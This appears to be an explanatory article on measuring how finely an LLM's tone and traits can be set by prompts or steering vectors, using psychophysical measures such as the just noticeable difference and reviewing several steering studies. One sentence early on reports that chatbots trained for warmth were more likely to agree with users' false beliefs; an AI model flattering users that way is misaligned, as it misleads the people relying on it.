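# Measuring how finely a language model's tone, style and traits can be set, with methods from psychophysics

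## What it means to set a trait finely

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write the same message in many tones, and the people who build or use them can choose the tone in advance. A writing assistant might have a formality control marked from 0 to 10. At 0, it drafts an email to a landlord the way a teenager texts a friend, and at 10, the email reads like a solicitor's letter. The two ends clearly differ, but it is much less obvious that 6 and 7 give different emails. The separate marks aren't evidence that they do, because the designer chose where to put them.

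Testing whether a model writes more formally at setting 7 than at setting 6 takes many emails from each setting, all answering the same request. A language model picks its words partly at random, so two emails written at 6 will also differ from each other, and a single email from 7 might be more formal by chance. A reader who can't see the settings compares the emails in pairs, one from each setting, and picks the more formal email in each pair. Picking the email from 7 half the time is no better than guessing, but picking it 95% of the time would show that the step from 6 to 7 makes a difference readers can detect.

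The *setting* is the value the experimenter chooses, here 6 or 7. The *realised intensity* is how strongly the trait is present in the output. *Resolution* is the smallest difference between two settings that gives outputs a reader can reliably tell apart.

Developers have practical reasons to set traits finely. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes shaping a model's character as "more of an art than a science" and looks for more precise control inside the network. Too much of a pleasant trait can also do harm. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) reported that accuracy fell by up to 30% in chatbots trained for warmth, which were also 40% more likely to agree with users' false beliefs.

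Commercial controls so far are coarse. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* documents menus for warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji, each of which can be set to More, Default or Less. In its example replies to a request for interview tips, the warmer one begins with "You've got this" and the cooler one with a sentence about company research. The menus arrived in December 2025, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe* states a preference for sliders. A slider improves on a three-option menu only if readers can distinguish the replies produced at its in-between positions.

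### Ways of setting a trait

The simplest control is the prompt, the text that tells the model what to do. It can contain an adverb ("write somewhat formally") or a number ("formality 7 out of 10"). *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2024) studies control by degrees, and one of its motivating examples is the formality of an email. It uses ten levels, 0 to 9, on the grounds that a continuous scale would be impossible to evaluate and that people rarely have extremely nuanced preferences. The ten levels were therefore a convenience and did not come from a count of distinguishable steps.

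The same adverb can set a trait to different levels in different models. Zhou and colleagues tried a universal list running from "extremely not" through "a little bit" to "extremely", and also searched for the phrases that worked best for each model. To reach level 3 of formality, the best phrase for GPT-4 was "Highly Inappropriate", while the best for Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, was close to "neutral". The order of the phrases also differed between models. A phrase that produces a slightly informal email in one model may therefore produce a different level of formality in another.

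The other main control works inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, its activations. A *steering vector* is a direction in the space of those numbers that corresponds, roughly, to more of a trait. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, set out the common way to build one. The experimenter collects texts that show the trait and texts that lack it or show its opposite, runs both groups through the model, records the activations at one layer, and averages each group. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

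$$\mathbf{v} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{+} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{-}$$

While the model writes, the experimenter adds a multiple of this vector to the activations $\mathbf{h}$ at that layer:

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + \alpha \mathbf{v}$$

The multiplier $\alpha$ is the *steering strength*. A value of zero leaves the model unchanged, and a negative value steers it towards the opposite of the trait. If $\alpha$ is too small, the trait does not appear, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent.

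Steering strength can take any value, such as 1.37, but being able to set the strength finely doesn't mean the trait can be controlled finely. Zhou and colleagues thought that intervening in the activations could potentially give much finer control than prompting, but in their experiments prompting did about as well or somewhat better. Formality is one of the easier traits to steer. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), formal and informal tone both ranked among the ten most steerable traits in each of the two models tested, while tweet style and screenplay format ranked near the bottom in both.

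### Judges and rating scales

A *judge* reads the emails and rates how formal they are. The judge can be a person, but in recent work it is usually a second language model. The experimenter gives it the text and a description of the trait, and it returns a score or a preference. Experimenters use model judges mainly because they can get through thousands of texts in the time a person needs for a few dozen.

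The scores generally use a form of Likert scale, named after the psychologist Rensis Likert, who in the 1930s measured attitudes by having people choose among graded answers from strong disapproval to strong approval. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, had GPT-4 score personality traits from 1 to 5. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, used a smaller OpenAI model and a scale from 0 to 4. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 100. Adding points to the scale does not make the judge better at telling texts apart, but a scale with too few points can hide a real difference, as when the emails from settings 6 and 7 differ but both get a 4.

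A judge can also compare two responses. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 choose the response with more of the trait, then converted many such choices into ratings. This method is close to the paired test of the formality dial described above.

### Three controls with ten levels each

A control can do badly at fine adjustment in several ways, and a single score tends to combine them. Imagine three formality controls, each with levels 1 to 10, and suppose for now that we can perfectly measure how formal the output is on the same scale.

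With the *erratic* control, emails written at 6 average 6.0 and emails written at 7 average 7.0, but individual emails vary widely, with a standard deviation of 2. The *saturating* control has a standard deviation of only 0.3, and its emails match the dial up to 5, but turning the dial higher has no further effect. The *bunched* control varies just as little and puts all ten levels in the right order, but each step adds only 0.1, so the averages range only from 4.6 to 5.5.

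If the emails scatter in a bell curve, the chance that one from the higher setting really is the more formal of a pair is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two averages, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation at each setting, and $\Phi$ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. (The ratio $\Delta/\sigma$ is what psychologists call sensitivity, or d′.)

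| Control | Averages at 6 and 7 | Standard deviation | Email from 7 more formal than email from 6 | Email from 10 more formal than email from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 6.0 and 7.0 | 2.0 | 64% | over 99% |
| Saturating | 5.0 and 5.0 | 0.3 | 50% | over 99% |
| Bunched | 5.1 and 5.2 | 0.3 | 59% | 98% |

All three controls pass a test of the extremes, but none has a dependable step between 6 and 7. The erratic control has perfect *calibration*, meaning that average realised intensity matches the intensity requested, but it is so inconsistent that a user who turns it from 6 to 7 gets a less formal email about one time in three. The saturating control is consistent, giving the right order between 3 and 4 99% of the time, but its *range* (the distance between the weakest and strongest realised intensity a control can reach while the text stays usable) stops halfway up the dial. The bunched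 control has a tiny range and poor calibration. Even so, if its standard deviation fell to 0.03, neighbouring levels would come out in the right order 99% of the time, which would give it excellent resolution without improving its range or calibration.

Real measurements come apart in the same way. When Zhou and colleagues set formality in GPT-4 with phrases chosen for that model, their calibration error was 0.73 and the average standard deviation within a level was 1.07. With the universal list of adverbs the calibration error rose to 1.75, while the standard deviation barely moved, at 1.03. The wording had shifted where the levels landed without making the output any more or less steady. (Their standard deviation runs across different requests, so it mixes the model's randomness with differences between one question and the next.)

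Saturation can begin before any steering. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* classes a trait as "natural" if the unsteered model already scores at least 70 out of 100 on it and strong steering adds no more than 10 points. A control for such a trait could have a hundred settings and still raise the score very little.

The bunched control matters most for reading the literature because its averages rise steadily, which is a common test of control. Hoppe and colleagues found that trait scores rose steadily with steering strength, and they concluded that their sliders give fine-grained control over individual traits. The steady rise is good evidence of order, but it does not show how far apart two strengths must be before single outputs reliably differ. Their procedure does include something closer to a threshold, since each slider's working range starts at the lowest strength that shifts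 the trait by a statistically significant amount. But significance depends on sample size, and with enough outputs a shift too small for any reader to notice would be significant.

Tests of widely spaced levels also leave open how finely a trait can be set. *Stable Personas* (2026) had models play characters with ADHD traits of low, moderate or high intensity, with fifty runs for each, and the conditions separated clearly. This suggests the models were consistent, but it is little evidence of whether a fourth level would fit between moderate and high.

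"Fine-grained" can also describe how specific a target is, which is how Xu and colleagues use it. At their coarse level the model should express autonomy, at the next level it should express autonomy through self-directed choice, and at the finest level it must use the word "self-authored". A model could do all of this perfectly and still have no control over how strongly it expresses a trait.

A wide range also doesn't mean that a user can reach a chosen point inside it. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what a model can produce from what people can get it to produce. Participants had five attempts to prompt a model to reproduce headlines that the same model had already written in a particular style. Raters were very satisfied with the results only 17% of the time. The task was harder than matching a tone, because participants had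 to match a whole headline and could not use words that appeared only in the target headline.

### From hearing tests to text

*Psychophysics* measures how a person's perception responds to a physical stimulus, mostly by finding thresholds. CUNY's *Psychophysical Methods*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes the absolute threshold, the least stimulus a person can detect, from the just noticeable difference (JND), the smallest change a person can detect between two stimuli. For lifted weights under good conditions, the JND is about 5%, so a person holding 100 grams notices an extra 5 grams, and a person holding 200 grams needs an extra 10. Ernst Weber proposed in the 1830s that the JND is a constant fraction of the starting value, a rule now called Weber's law. It holds only approximately, and poorly for very faint stimuli.

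Gustav Fechner, a German physicist turned philosopher, built a programme on this in his *Elements of Psychophysics* of 1860. Fechner wanted to measure sensation itself, which no instrument can reach. His way round the problem was to measure what people can tell apart and use the JND as the unit. If each noticeable step multiplies the stimulus by $1+k$, the number of steps from $I_0$ up to $I$ is

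$$n = \frac{\ln(I/I_0)}{\ln(1+k)}$$

With $k = 0.05$, doubling a weight takes about fourteen noticeable steps, whether it starts at 100 or 200 grams. Later psychologists disputed the assumption that all noticeable steps feel equally large. Researchers can still measure how finely a scale divides without asking anyone to put a number on a sensation, and this more modest part of the idea is the one that suits a formality dial.

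The roles of stimulus and listener change when the method is applied to text. In a hearing test, the audiologist plays a tone at a known loudness, which a sound meter can confirm, and the listener reports whether they heard it. The test measures the listener. Some work on AI keeps this arrangement but tests a model instead of a person. *A Stevens's Power Law Check-up of GPT-5.5's Implicit Reading of Visual Encoding* (2026) varies visual stimuli over controlled ranges and fits a curve to the model's numerical answers.

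When an experimenter sets a formality control, they know the setting, but the judge reads text that the model generates from it. Outputs produced at the same setting vary in realised intensity, and this variation is *generation noise*. The judge then adds *judge noise*, since it may assess the same email differently on a second reading. Realised intensity can rarely be measured without a judge. Conciseness is an exception, which Zhou and colleagues could measure by counting words, but formality and warmth can only be assessed through somebody's judgment.

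A threshold measured this way therefore depends on both the model and the judge. If the judge cannot tell emails written at 6 from emails written at 7, the model may have written them alike, or the judge may have missed a difference that an experienced copy-editor would catch. A more sensitive judge would lower the threshold for the same model.

A decibel means the same thing in every clinic, but a step in steering strength is meaningful only for a particular vector. If the vector is made twice as long, half the strength has the same effect. Comparing a JND of 0.4 in steering strength with a JND of one level on a prompted scale therefore requires converting both to a common measure, such as the number of distinguishable steps each control has across its range.

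## The smallest reliable difference as a measure of resolution

Psychologists call the paired test of the formality dial a *forced-choice* trial, because the judge must pick the more formal of the two emails and can't answer "about the same". The judge doesn't have to decide how formal an email must be to count as formal. That private standard, called the criterion, complicates yes-or-no questions.

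Some bias remains because people often favour one of the two positions, as Landy reports in *Signal Detection Theory*. Language models can do this to an extreme degree. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) asked models which of two quantities was larger and at first got 50% accuracy, because the answers followed position. After Cacioli labelled the options A and B and used each model's own chat format, one model still scored 50% on pairs as easy as 47 and 83. An experimenter therefore has to randomise which email comes first, so that a preference for one position isn't mistaken for an ability to judge formality.

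### The psychometric function

If the experimenter repeats the trial with larger and smaller gaps between the settings and plots accuracy against the gap, the result is a *psychometric function*. Balestrucci, Mezzetti and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Psychophysical Data in R*, give its general form, which for a gap $\Delta$ is

$$\psi(\Delta) = \gamma + (1 - \gamma - \lambda)\,F(\Delta)$$

Here $F$ rises from 0 when the settings are identical towards 1 when they are far apart, and its *slope* is how quickly it rises. The *guess rate* $\gamma$ is the accuracy when there is no difference to detect, which is 0.5 with two options. The *lapse rate* $\lambda$ is how far accuracy stays below 1 even when the difference is very large.

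The *threshold* is the gap at which accuracy reaches a chosen level. Loomis, in *Psychophysical Tasks and Methods*, gives 75% as the usual choice because it is halfway between guessing and perfect performance. When the gap is between two settings, the threshold is called the just-noticeable difference (JND).

A person lapses by losing concentration or pressing the wrong key. A model judge might lapse by answering in the wrong format. If lapses cap accuracy at 95%, the gap needed for 75% correct grows by about 13%, even though the emails haven't changed. *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments* accounts for this by fitting a lapse rate between 0 and 0.1. Errors on the widest gap tested aren't necessarily lapses, because even that gap can be hard to judge, as it would be if a formality control had a narrow range. *Lapses in perceptual decisions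 reflect exploration* therefore counts only the errors that remain where the fitted curve levels off.

### From noise to a number of steps

The threshold can be worked out from the size of the trait's response and the amount of noise. Suppose emails written at setting $x$ get judged intensities that average $m(x)$ and vary around that average for two independent reasons, generation noise and judge noise. Their variances add:

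$$s^2 = \sigma_{\text{generation}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{judge}}^2$$

With this total as the standard deviation, the sensitivity between settings $x_1$ and $x_2$ is

$$d' = \frac{m(x_2) - m(x_1)}{s}$$

In a forced choice, the judge compares two noisy values and picks the larger. The difference between them averages $m(x_2) - m(x_1)$, and because both values are noisy, its standard deviation is $s\sqrt{2}$. The judge is right whenever the difference comes out positive, which gives the formula already used for the three ten-level controls, now with judge noise included:

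$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the same formula, on the assumption that both distributions are bell curves with equal spread. Accuracy reaches 75% when $d'/\sqrt{2}$ is 0.6745, so $d'$ must be 0.954. A small increase $\Delta x$ in the setting raises the average by about $m'(x)\,\Delta x$, where $m'(x)$ is the slope of the response at that point. The JND there is therefore

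$$\text{JND}(x) = \frac{0.954\,s}{m'(x)}$$

and the number of distinguishable steps between settings $a$ and $b$ is

$$N = \int_a^b \frac{m'(x)}{0.954\,s}\,dx$$

This integral is close to Fechner's original idea. Dzhafarov and Colonius argue that adding up sensitivity along a scale was more central to his approach than thresholds were. The integral also doesn't depend on the dial's units. If a designer renumbers a 0–10 dial as 0–100, $N$ stays the same, because there are ten times as many units and each has a tenth of the effect. Where a control has saturated, $m'(x)$ is zero, the JND is infinite, and that stretch of the dial adds no steps.

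A hypothetical formality control has settings from 0 to 10, and judged formality rises by 6 points per unit. The generation noise has a standard deviation of 8 points and the judge noise 6, for a total of $\sqrt{64 + 36} = 10$. The JND is therefore $0.954 \times 10 / 6$, or about 1.6 units, and the full range spans about 6.3 JNDs. The judge's scores put emails from neighbouring settings, such as 6 and 7, in the right order 66% of the time. This rises to 80% for settings two units apart and 90% for settings three units apart.

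The count of six steps depends on the 75% standard, which is a convention. If a company wanted the order to be right 95% of the time, the same control would have only 2.6 steps. Under these assumptions, a stricter standard reduces every control's count by the same factor, so it wouldn't change which of two controls is finer.

### One reply or an average

The step count also depends on what the judge compares. The table keeps the same control and changes only the comparison.

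| What the judge compares | Total SD | JND in dial units | Steps from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single emails, each read once | 10 | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| Single emails, read by a noiseless judge | 8 | 1.3 | 7.9 |
| Single emails, each scored as the average of 16 readings | 8.1 | 1.3 | 7.7 |
| Averages of 16 emails, each read once | 2.5 | 0.4 | 25 |
| Single emails answering different requests | 14.1 | 2.2 | 4.4 |

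Averaging sixteen readings of the same email removes most of the judge noise but leaves the random variation between emails. Averaging over sixteen different emails reduces both kinds of noise and quadruples the number of steps. With 10,000 emails per setting, there would be over 600 steps. An experimenter can make any control whose average rises at all look as fine as they like by averaging more outputs, so an averaged resolution can't be interpreted without the number of outputs in each average.

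The last row adds a third source of variation, the request itself. A complaint to a bank, for example, calls for a more formal reply than a question about a recipe. These differences between requests are assumed to have a standard deviation of 10 points. They cancel if both replies in a pair answer the same request, but otherwise they add to the noise and the count falls to 4.4.

The right figure depends on how the control is used. Someone who moves a slider and regenerates one email needs the figure for single replies with the request held fixed. An operator choosing a tone for a support bot that sends thousands of replies may care only about the average. Resolution therefore has no definite value until the experimenter specifies the number of outputs and whether the prompt is fixed. From here on, "JND" without qualification means the JND for single replies to the same prompt.

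### Controls that break the assumptions

The formulas assume that a trait rises smoothly, with steady noise, on every prompt. Real controls may do none of this.

Suppose a model writes only two kinds of email, a casual one scoring about 20 and a formal one scoring about 80. A dial sets the probability of the formal kind, from 0% at setting 0 to 100% at setting 10, so the average score rises by 6 points per unit, as before. When both emails in a pair are the same kind, the judge can only guess, and accuracy is 50% plus half the difference between the two probabilities. Reaching 75% takes a gap of 5 units, so the dial has two steps. If the scores within each kind have a standard deviation of 10, the integral gives 2.6 steps, which is slightly too high because the scores don't form a bell curve.

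The measured accuracy is still valid here because it doesn't depend on bell curves. *Task-Based Optimization of Computed Tomography Imaging Systems* (2015) notes that forced-choice accuracy equals the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of how well two distributions separate, for any quantity on which the observer bases the choice. But even the correct count of two steps is misleading, since at setting 5 the user gets either a casual email or a formal one, never a moderately formal one. Averages of sixteen emails would show about ten steps on this dial. An experimenter has to look at the spread of single outputs as well as the JND.

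A different problem arises when the noise grows with the trait. Suppose the average rises from 20 to 80 again, but the standard deviation is always a fifth of the average. At setting 5 the average is 50, the standard deviation is 10 and the JND is 1.6 units, the same as for the original control. But the JND is 0.6 units at the bottom of the dial and 2.5 at the top. The full dial holds about seven steps, most of them in the lower half. Measuring only at setting 5 and assuming the JND is the same everywhere would give nearly the right number of steps, but it would miss that finer adjustment is possible at low settings than at high ones.

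The definition works least well for a control that acts only on some prompts. Suppose it behaves like the original control on half of all requests and does nothing on the others. However far apart the settings are, the judge gets nearly all of the first half right and guesses on the second, so overall accuracy approaches 75% but never reaches it, and the pooled JND doesn't exist. A fit that allows any lapse rate would match this curve perfectly with a lapse rate of 25% and a JND of 1.6 units, wrongly attributing the control's failures to lapses by the judge. The cap of 0.1 on the lapse rate would make the fit visibly poor, but reporting accuracy for each prompt is a better remedy.

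*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* found that how well steering works depends on the context as well as the trait, and that many traits could not be steered reliably without making the output incoherent.

### Whether the JND should be constant

Under Weber's law, the JND grows in proportion to the starting value. There is no general reason to expect a trait control to follow this law or to have a constant JND. The JND is constant only if $m'(x)/s$ stays the same along the dial. *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* describes the simplest cases, in which the noise is constant. A linear response then gives a constant JND, and a logarithmic response gives Weber's law.

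Noise can produce Weber's law even when the response is a straight line. Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli (2024), in *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli*, define sensitivity as the slope of the average response divided by the standard deviation of the noise, which is proportional to the inverse of the JND. They show that Weber's law follows from a logarithmic response with constant noise, from a straight-line response with proportional noise, from a third combination based on the random firing of neurons, and from infinitely many others. JNDs alone are therefore not enough to determine how a trait responds to its setting.

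For the same reason, equal numbers of JNDs can cover different amounts of formality. Aguilar, Maertens and Vincent (2026), in *Using simulation to disambiguate transducer and noise*, point out that a JND measures distance only relative to the noise. In the control with growing noise, one JND at the top covers about four times as many points of formality as one at the bottom. An experimenter can't directly observe the noise in a person's perception, but can generate a hundred emails at one setting and see how much they vary, at least as far as the judge can score them.

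Weber's law also needs a meaningful zero, which weight has but a formality dial lacks, because "formality 0" is just a label. A JND of 1.6 at setting 5 is 32% of the setting. If the designer renumbers the dial to run from 10 to 20, setting 5 becomes 15 and the same JND is 11% of the setting. Steering strength has a natural zero, the unsteered model, so it makes sense to ask whether the JND at strength 4 is twice the JND at strength 2. Even for steering strength, the law must fail near zero, where it predicts that the judge could detect a vanishingly small change despite the generation noise.

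The limited evidence suggests measuring the JND at several points on the scale and separately for each trait. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) sorted steered outputs into understeered, successful and oversteered. How quickly the mix changed with steering strength differed substantially between concepts, and with one steering method, one model needed a range of strengths more than 20 times smaller than the other two. These categories are too coarse to yield a JND. Aguilar and colleagues estimate that measuring one properly takes 100 to 150 trials for each point on the scale.

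### Weber's law inside language models

Cacioli's study is the most direct test of Weber's law in language models so far. Cacioli first examined how three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters represent numbers internally. The distance between the representations of two numbers followed their ratio more closely than their difference, so 10 and 20 were about as far apart as 100 and 200. This logarithmic pattern fit better than a linear one in every layer of primary interest. The two models tested on durations and distances showed the same pattern.

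The models' behaviour was less consistent. In the main task, they had to pick the larger of two quantities, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". The Weber fraction, which is the threshold divided by the starting value, was 0.20 for Llama and 0.18 for Qwen. Both are inside the human range of 0.10 to 0.25, but the uncertainty intervals were wide, at 0.04 to 0.36 and 0.04 to 1.53. Mistral's fraction was 0.53, and its accuracy followed the absolute difference between the numbers more closely than their ratio. Llama and Mistral performed at chance on durations and distances. The cause may be trouble converting between units, since the pairs mixed minutes with hours and Cacioli did not run the planned single-unit version.

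The Llama result also fits the textbook curve poorly. Llama's accuracy was 75% when the quantities differed by 5%, but only 89% when one was three times the other. A person with a Weber fraction of 0.20 would almost never miss a threefold difference. Some of Llama's errors were probably unrelated to the size of the difference.

These results don't establish what to expect from a formality control. The models in the study were observers, answering questions about quantities with a known right answer, whereas the resolution of a formality control depends on how much a model's own outputs vary. Cacioli removed that variation by always taking each model's most probable answer. Even for numbers, logarithmic representations didn't guarantee logarithmic behaviour, and altering the layers where the pattern was strongest barely changed the answers. The study does suggest a hypothesis to test on prompted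 scales. If a model represents 8 and 9 as closer together than 2 and 3, then "formality 8" and "formality 9" might produce more similar emails than "formality 2" and "formality 3", though nobody has shown this.

Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, also tested models as observers. They had nine models estimate lengths, locations, distances and durations, and some models' estimates shifted towards the middle of the range, as people's do. This finding is more relevant to models used as judges. A judge that compresses its scores towards the middle makes a control's range look smaller, but $d'$ stays the same if the noise shrinks by the same factor.

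### Steps compared with bits

Another way to measure resolution is to show the judge one email and ask which setting produced it. Loomis describes the equivalent task for human subjects, who learn a numbered set of stimuli and then name the number of each one they are shown. Researchers often score it by the information transmitted, also called mutual information:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

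$H(X)$ is the uncertainty about the setting, in bits, before the judged intensity is known, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. One bit is enough to tell two equally likely settings apart without error.

When the original control's eleven settings are used equally often, the mutual information is about 1.1 bits. Using only settings 0 and 10 would give almost one bit. The control therefore carries barely more information per email than an error-free switch with two positions, even though it has six distinguishable steps. This is because a step requires only 75% accuracy and the judge has a second email for comparison, while identifying a setting from a single email is much harder. For very fine controls, a little over four steps make up one perfectly identifiable level.

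Mutual information works well for the two-style control, which scores 0.36 bits, because it doesn't assume bell curves. However, it doesn't take the order of the settings into account. If a fault swapped the outputs of settings 2 and 9, the mutual information would not change, whereas forced-choice accuracy for those two settings would fall well below 50%. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (Zhang, 2025) describes a related problem in economic models of attention. Costs based on Shannon's measure of information don't reflect that similar states are harder to tell apart than distant ones, so the paper instead uses Fisher information, which measures how well neighbouring values can be distinguished. Order matters for a dial that people turn up or down, so the number of steps is the more useful measure. Mutual information is a helpful check when outputs may fall into separate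 styles, provided the experimenter calculates it from judged formality. Calculated from the whole text, it would also count a sign-off that appears only at setting 7, even if the emails were no more formal than those at 6.

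## How a trait responds across the range of a setting

The JND depends on the noise and the slope of the response. The examples so far have mostly used a constant slope, with judged formality rising by 6 points for every unit of the dial. Real traits rarely respond this evenly. As an experimenter strengthens a control from zero, the trait may barely change at first, then climb, then level off. At still higher strengths, the text loses coherence and the trait can fade too.

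A graph of average realised intensity against the setting is called a *response curve*. Suppose the formality control has an S-shaped one:

$$m(x) = 20 + \frac{60}{1 + e^{-(x-5)}}$$

The average still runs from about 20 to about 80, and the total noise still has a standard deviation of 10 points. The table compares the JND from the formula with the increase in the setting a judge would actually need to reach 75% correct.

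| Setting | Average formality | Slope (points per unit) | JND from the formula | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 1.1 | 9.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 27 | 6.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 50 | 15 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 7 | 73 | 6.3 | 1.5 | none is enough |
| 9 | 79 | 1.1 | 9.0 | none is enough |

The formula works well at setting 5, where the curve is nearly straight. At setting 1 it greatly overestimates the change in setting needed, because the curve steepens as the setting increases. At setting 7 the average score is only 7 points below its ceiling, and the judge needs a difference of about 9.5, so raising the setting further never produces an email that is reliably more formal.

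This control has 6.2 distinguishable steps, nearly the same as the straight-line version's 6.3. When the noise is constant, the number of steps is the total rise divided by $0.954\,s$, whatever the curve's shape. The shape does determine where the steps are, and here nearly five of the six lie between settings 3 and 7.

### Eight steering strengths rated by people

In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) used human readers to trace curves like this. They built steering vectors for six emotions from labelled Reddit comments and added them at every layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They tested strengths from 0 to 0.35 in steps of 0.05, and went no higher because stronger steering often produced badly degraded text in pilot runs.

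The model answered 19 prompts, such as "Compare the quality of coffee and tea", once at each strength of each emotion. Ten native English speakers per prompt, 190 in all, rated all 48 texts for their prompt, scoring each from 0 to 7 for every emotion and for comprehensibility. The study collected over 7,000 ratings.

The table gives the average rating of each emotion in texts steered towards it, followed by three effect sizes. Each effect size is a partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings associated with a factor after excluding variation explained by the other effects in the analysis.

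| Emotion | Average at 0 | Average at 0.35 | Effect of strength | Effect of target emotion | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | 0.291 | 0.616 | 0.238 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | 0.113 | 0.540 | 0.179 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | 0.223 | 0.618 | 0.125 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | 0.097 | 0.461 | 0.117 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | 0.068 | 0.396 | 0.098 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.043 | 0.042 | 0.013 |

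The effect sizes of 0.616 for disgust and 0.540 for fear measure how much it mattered which emotion the vector targeted, although the paper's abstract quotes them in a sentence about moderate steering strengths. The effect sizes for strength don't isolate an emotion's response to its own vector either, because they average over texts steered towards all six emotions. Averaged over all six vectors, the joy rating fell from about 2.5 at a strength of zero to about 1.1 at 0.35, because steering towards disgust or fear removed joy. Part of joy's effect size of 0.223 for strength therefore reflects its disappearance from texts steered towards other emotions.

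The averages at each strength are more useful for measuring resolution. Disgust follows the S-shape fairly well, with averages of 0.75, 0.78, 1.32, 1.98, 3.21, 4.54, 4.60 and 4.86. The curve starts flat, rises steeply between strengths of 0.15 and 0.25, and then levels off. Joy, by contrast, starts at 2.57 because the unsteered model already writes cheerfully, and its largest rise comes in the first step, to 3.46. It peaks at 4.63 at a strength of 0.30 and then drops. Surprise shows no meaningful response.

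Some of the small changes are probably due to chance. The average anger rating fell from 1.97 at a strength of 0.10 to 1.63 at 0.15, but each average comes from only 19 texts. Readers also rated the unsteered text for their prompt six times, once in each emotion's series, and the average sadness rating for those identical texts varied from 1.12 to 1.35. A change of 0.1 or 0.2 between neighbouring strengths therefore means little.

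### What the ratings imply about neighbouring strengths

Diallo and colleagues report no tests between adjacent strengths, which would have been the most direct evidence on resolution, but their means and standard deviations allow a rough estimate. Between strengths of 0.20 and 0.25, the mean disgust rating rises by 1.33 points, with standard deviations of 2.76 and 2.52. If the ratings were normally distributed, a rating drawn from the higher strength would exceed one drawn from the lower strength about 64% of the time. The JND in this steepest part of the disgust curve is about 0.09, nearly two of the experiment's steps. The full range of strengths spans fewer than two JNDs for disgust.

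Joy does worse. Comparing its peak at 0.30 with no steering gives only 72%, so by this measure the entire range contains less than one JND.

These estimates are probably too low for someone who moves a slider and compares two replies. The standard deviations include differences between prompts and disagreement between readers about how to use the scale, and both would largely cancel if one person compared two answers to the same prompt. Many ratings were close to zero, so the bell curve is a poor fit at low strengths. The data can't be used to estimate the generation noise for a single prompt, because the model wrote only one text for each combination of prompt, emotion and strength.

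Readers disagreed substantially. On the five emotions that responded to steering, the paper's reliability figures, where 1 would be perfect agreement, ranged from 0.24 to 0.43 for a single reader and from 0.71 to 0.87 for the average of ten readers. Only the ten-reader figures are described as high in the abstract. A control can therefore look dependable when ten readers' ratings are averaged, even though an individual reader often misses the change.

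Loss of coherence limits the range further. Comprehensibility was stable up to a strength of about 0.15 and then declined, slightly for joy and sadness and steeply for disgust. For disgust, it fell from 5.70 at 0.15 to 2.77 at 0.35. Strength had a larger effect on comprehensibility (0.488) than on the rating of any emotion. The paper therefore recommends strengths around 0.15, but at that strength the disgust rating has made only 30% of its total rise and the fear rating 33%. For these two emotions, most of the distinguishable steps are above 0.15, where the text becomes less comprehensible.

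The plateau also depends on whether people or a classifier do the rating. An automatic emotion classifier gave disgust and fear scores close to its maximum of 1 at the highest strengths, while the average human rating never passed 5 out of 7. The two sets of averages still correlated at 0.985 for disgust and 0.973 for fear. But two rising curves of eight points each can correlate highly and still level off differently, and a classifier close to its maximum score can fail to register steps that people would notice.

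### Straight lines and inverted U's

Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) report a much simpler response in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, where they call their steering vectors "reliable, near-linear control knobs". They steered models of 1 to 32 billion parameters towards and away from the Big Five personality traits, such as openness and agreeableness, and scored short answers to everyday scenarios. For each trait and direction, they raised the steering strength in whole steps until the text stopped being fluent, and noted the strength with the largest effect. They then tested ten equally spaced strengths from zero to that one and fitted a straight line to the average scores.

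The fit was good. R² was at least 0.95 for 48% of the 130 curves from 13 models, meaning the line accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the averages. R² was at least 0.85 for 89% of the curves and at least 0.75 for 96%.

This is good evidence that average intensity rises along most of the usable range, but weaker evidence that the JND is constant, because R² is not very sensitive to changes in slope. For example, if an S-curve climbs from 2% to 98% of its full height and is sampled at ten equally spaced points, a straight line fits those points with an R² of 0.96, which would put the curve in the "near-linear" group. But the curve is 14 times steeper in the middle than at the ends, so with constant noise the formula would give a JND 14 times larger at the ends. Blas and colleagues also had the models always choose the most probable next word, which removes the random variation between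 outputs. Their curves therefore show the slope but not the generation noise, and calculating a JND requires both.

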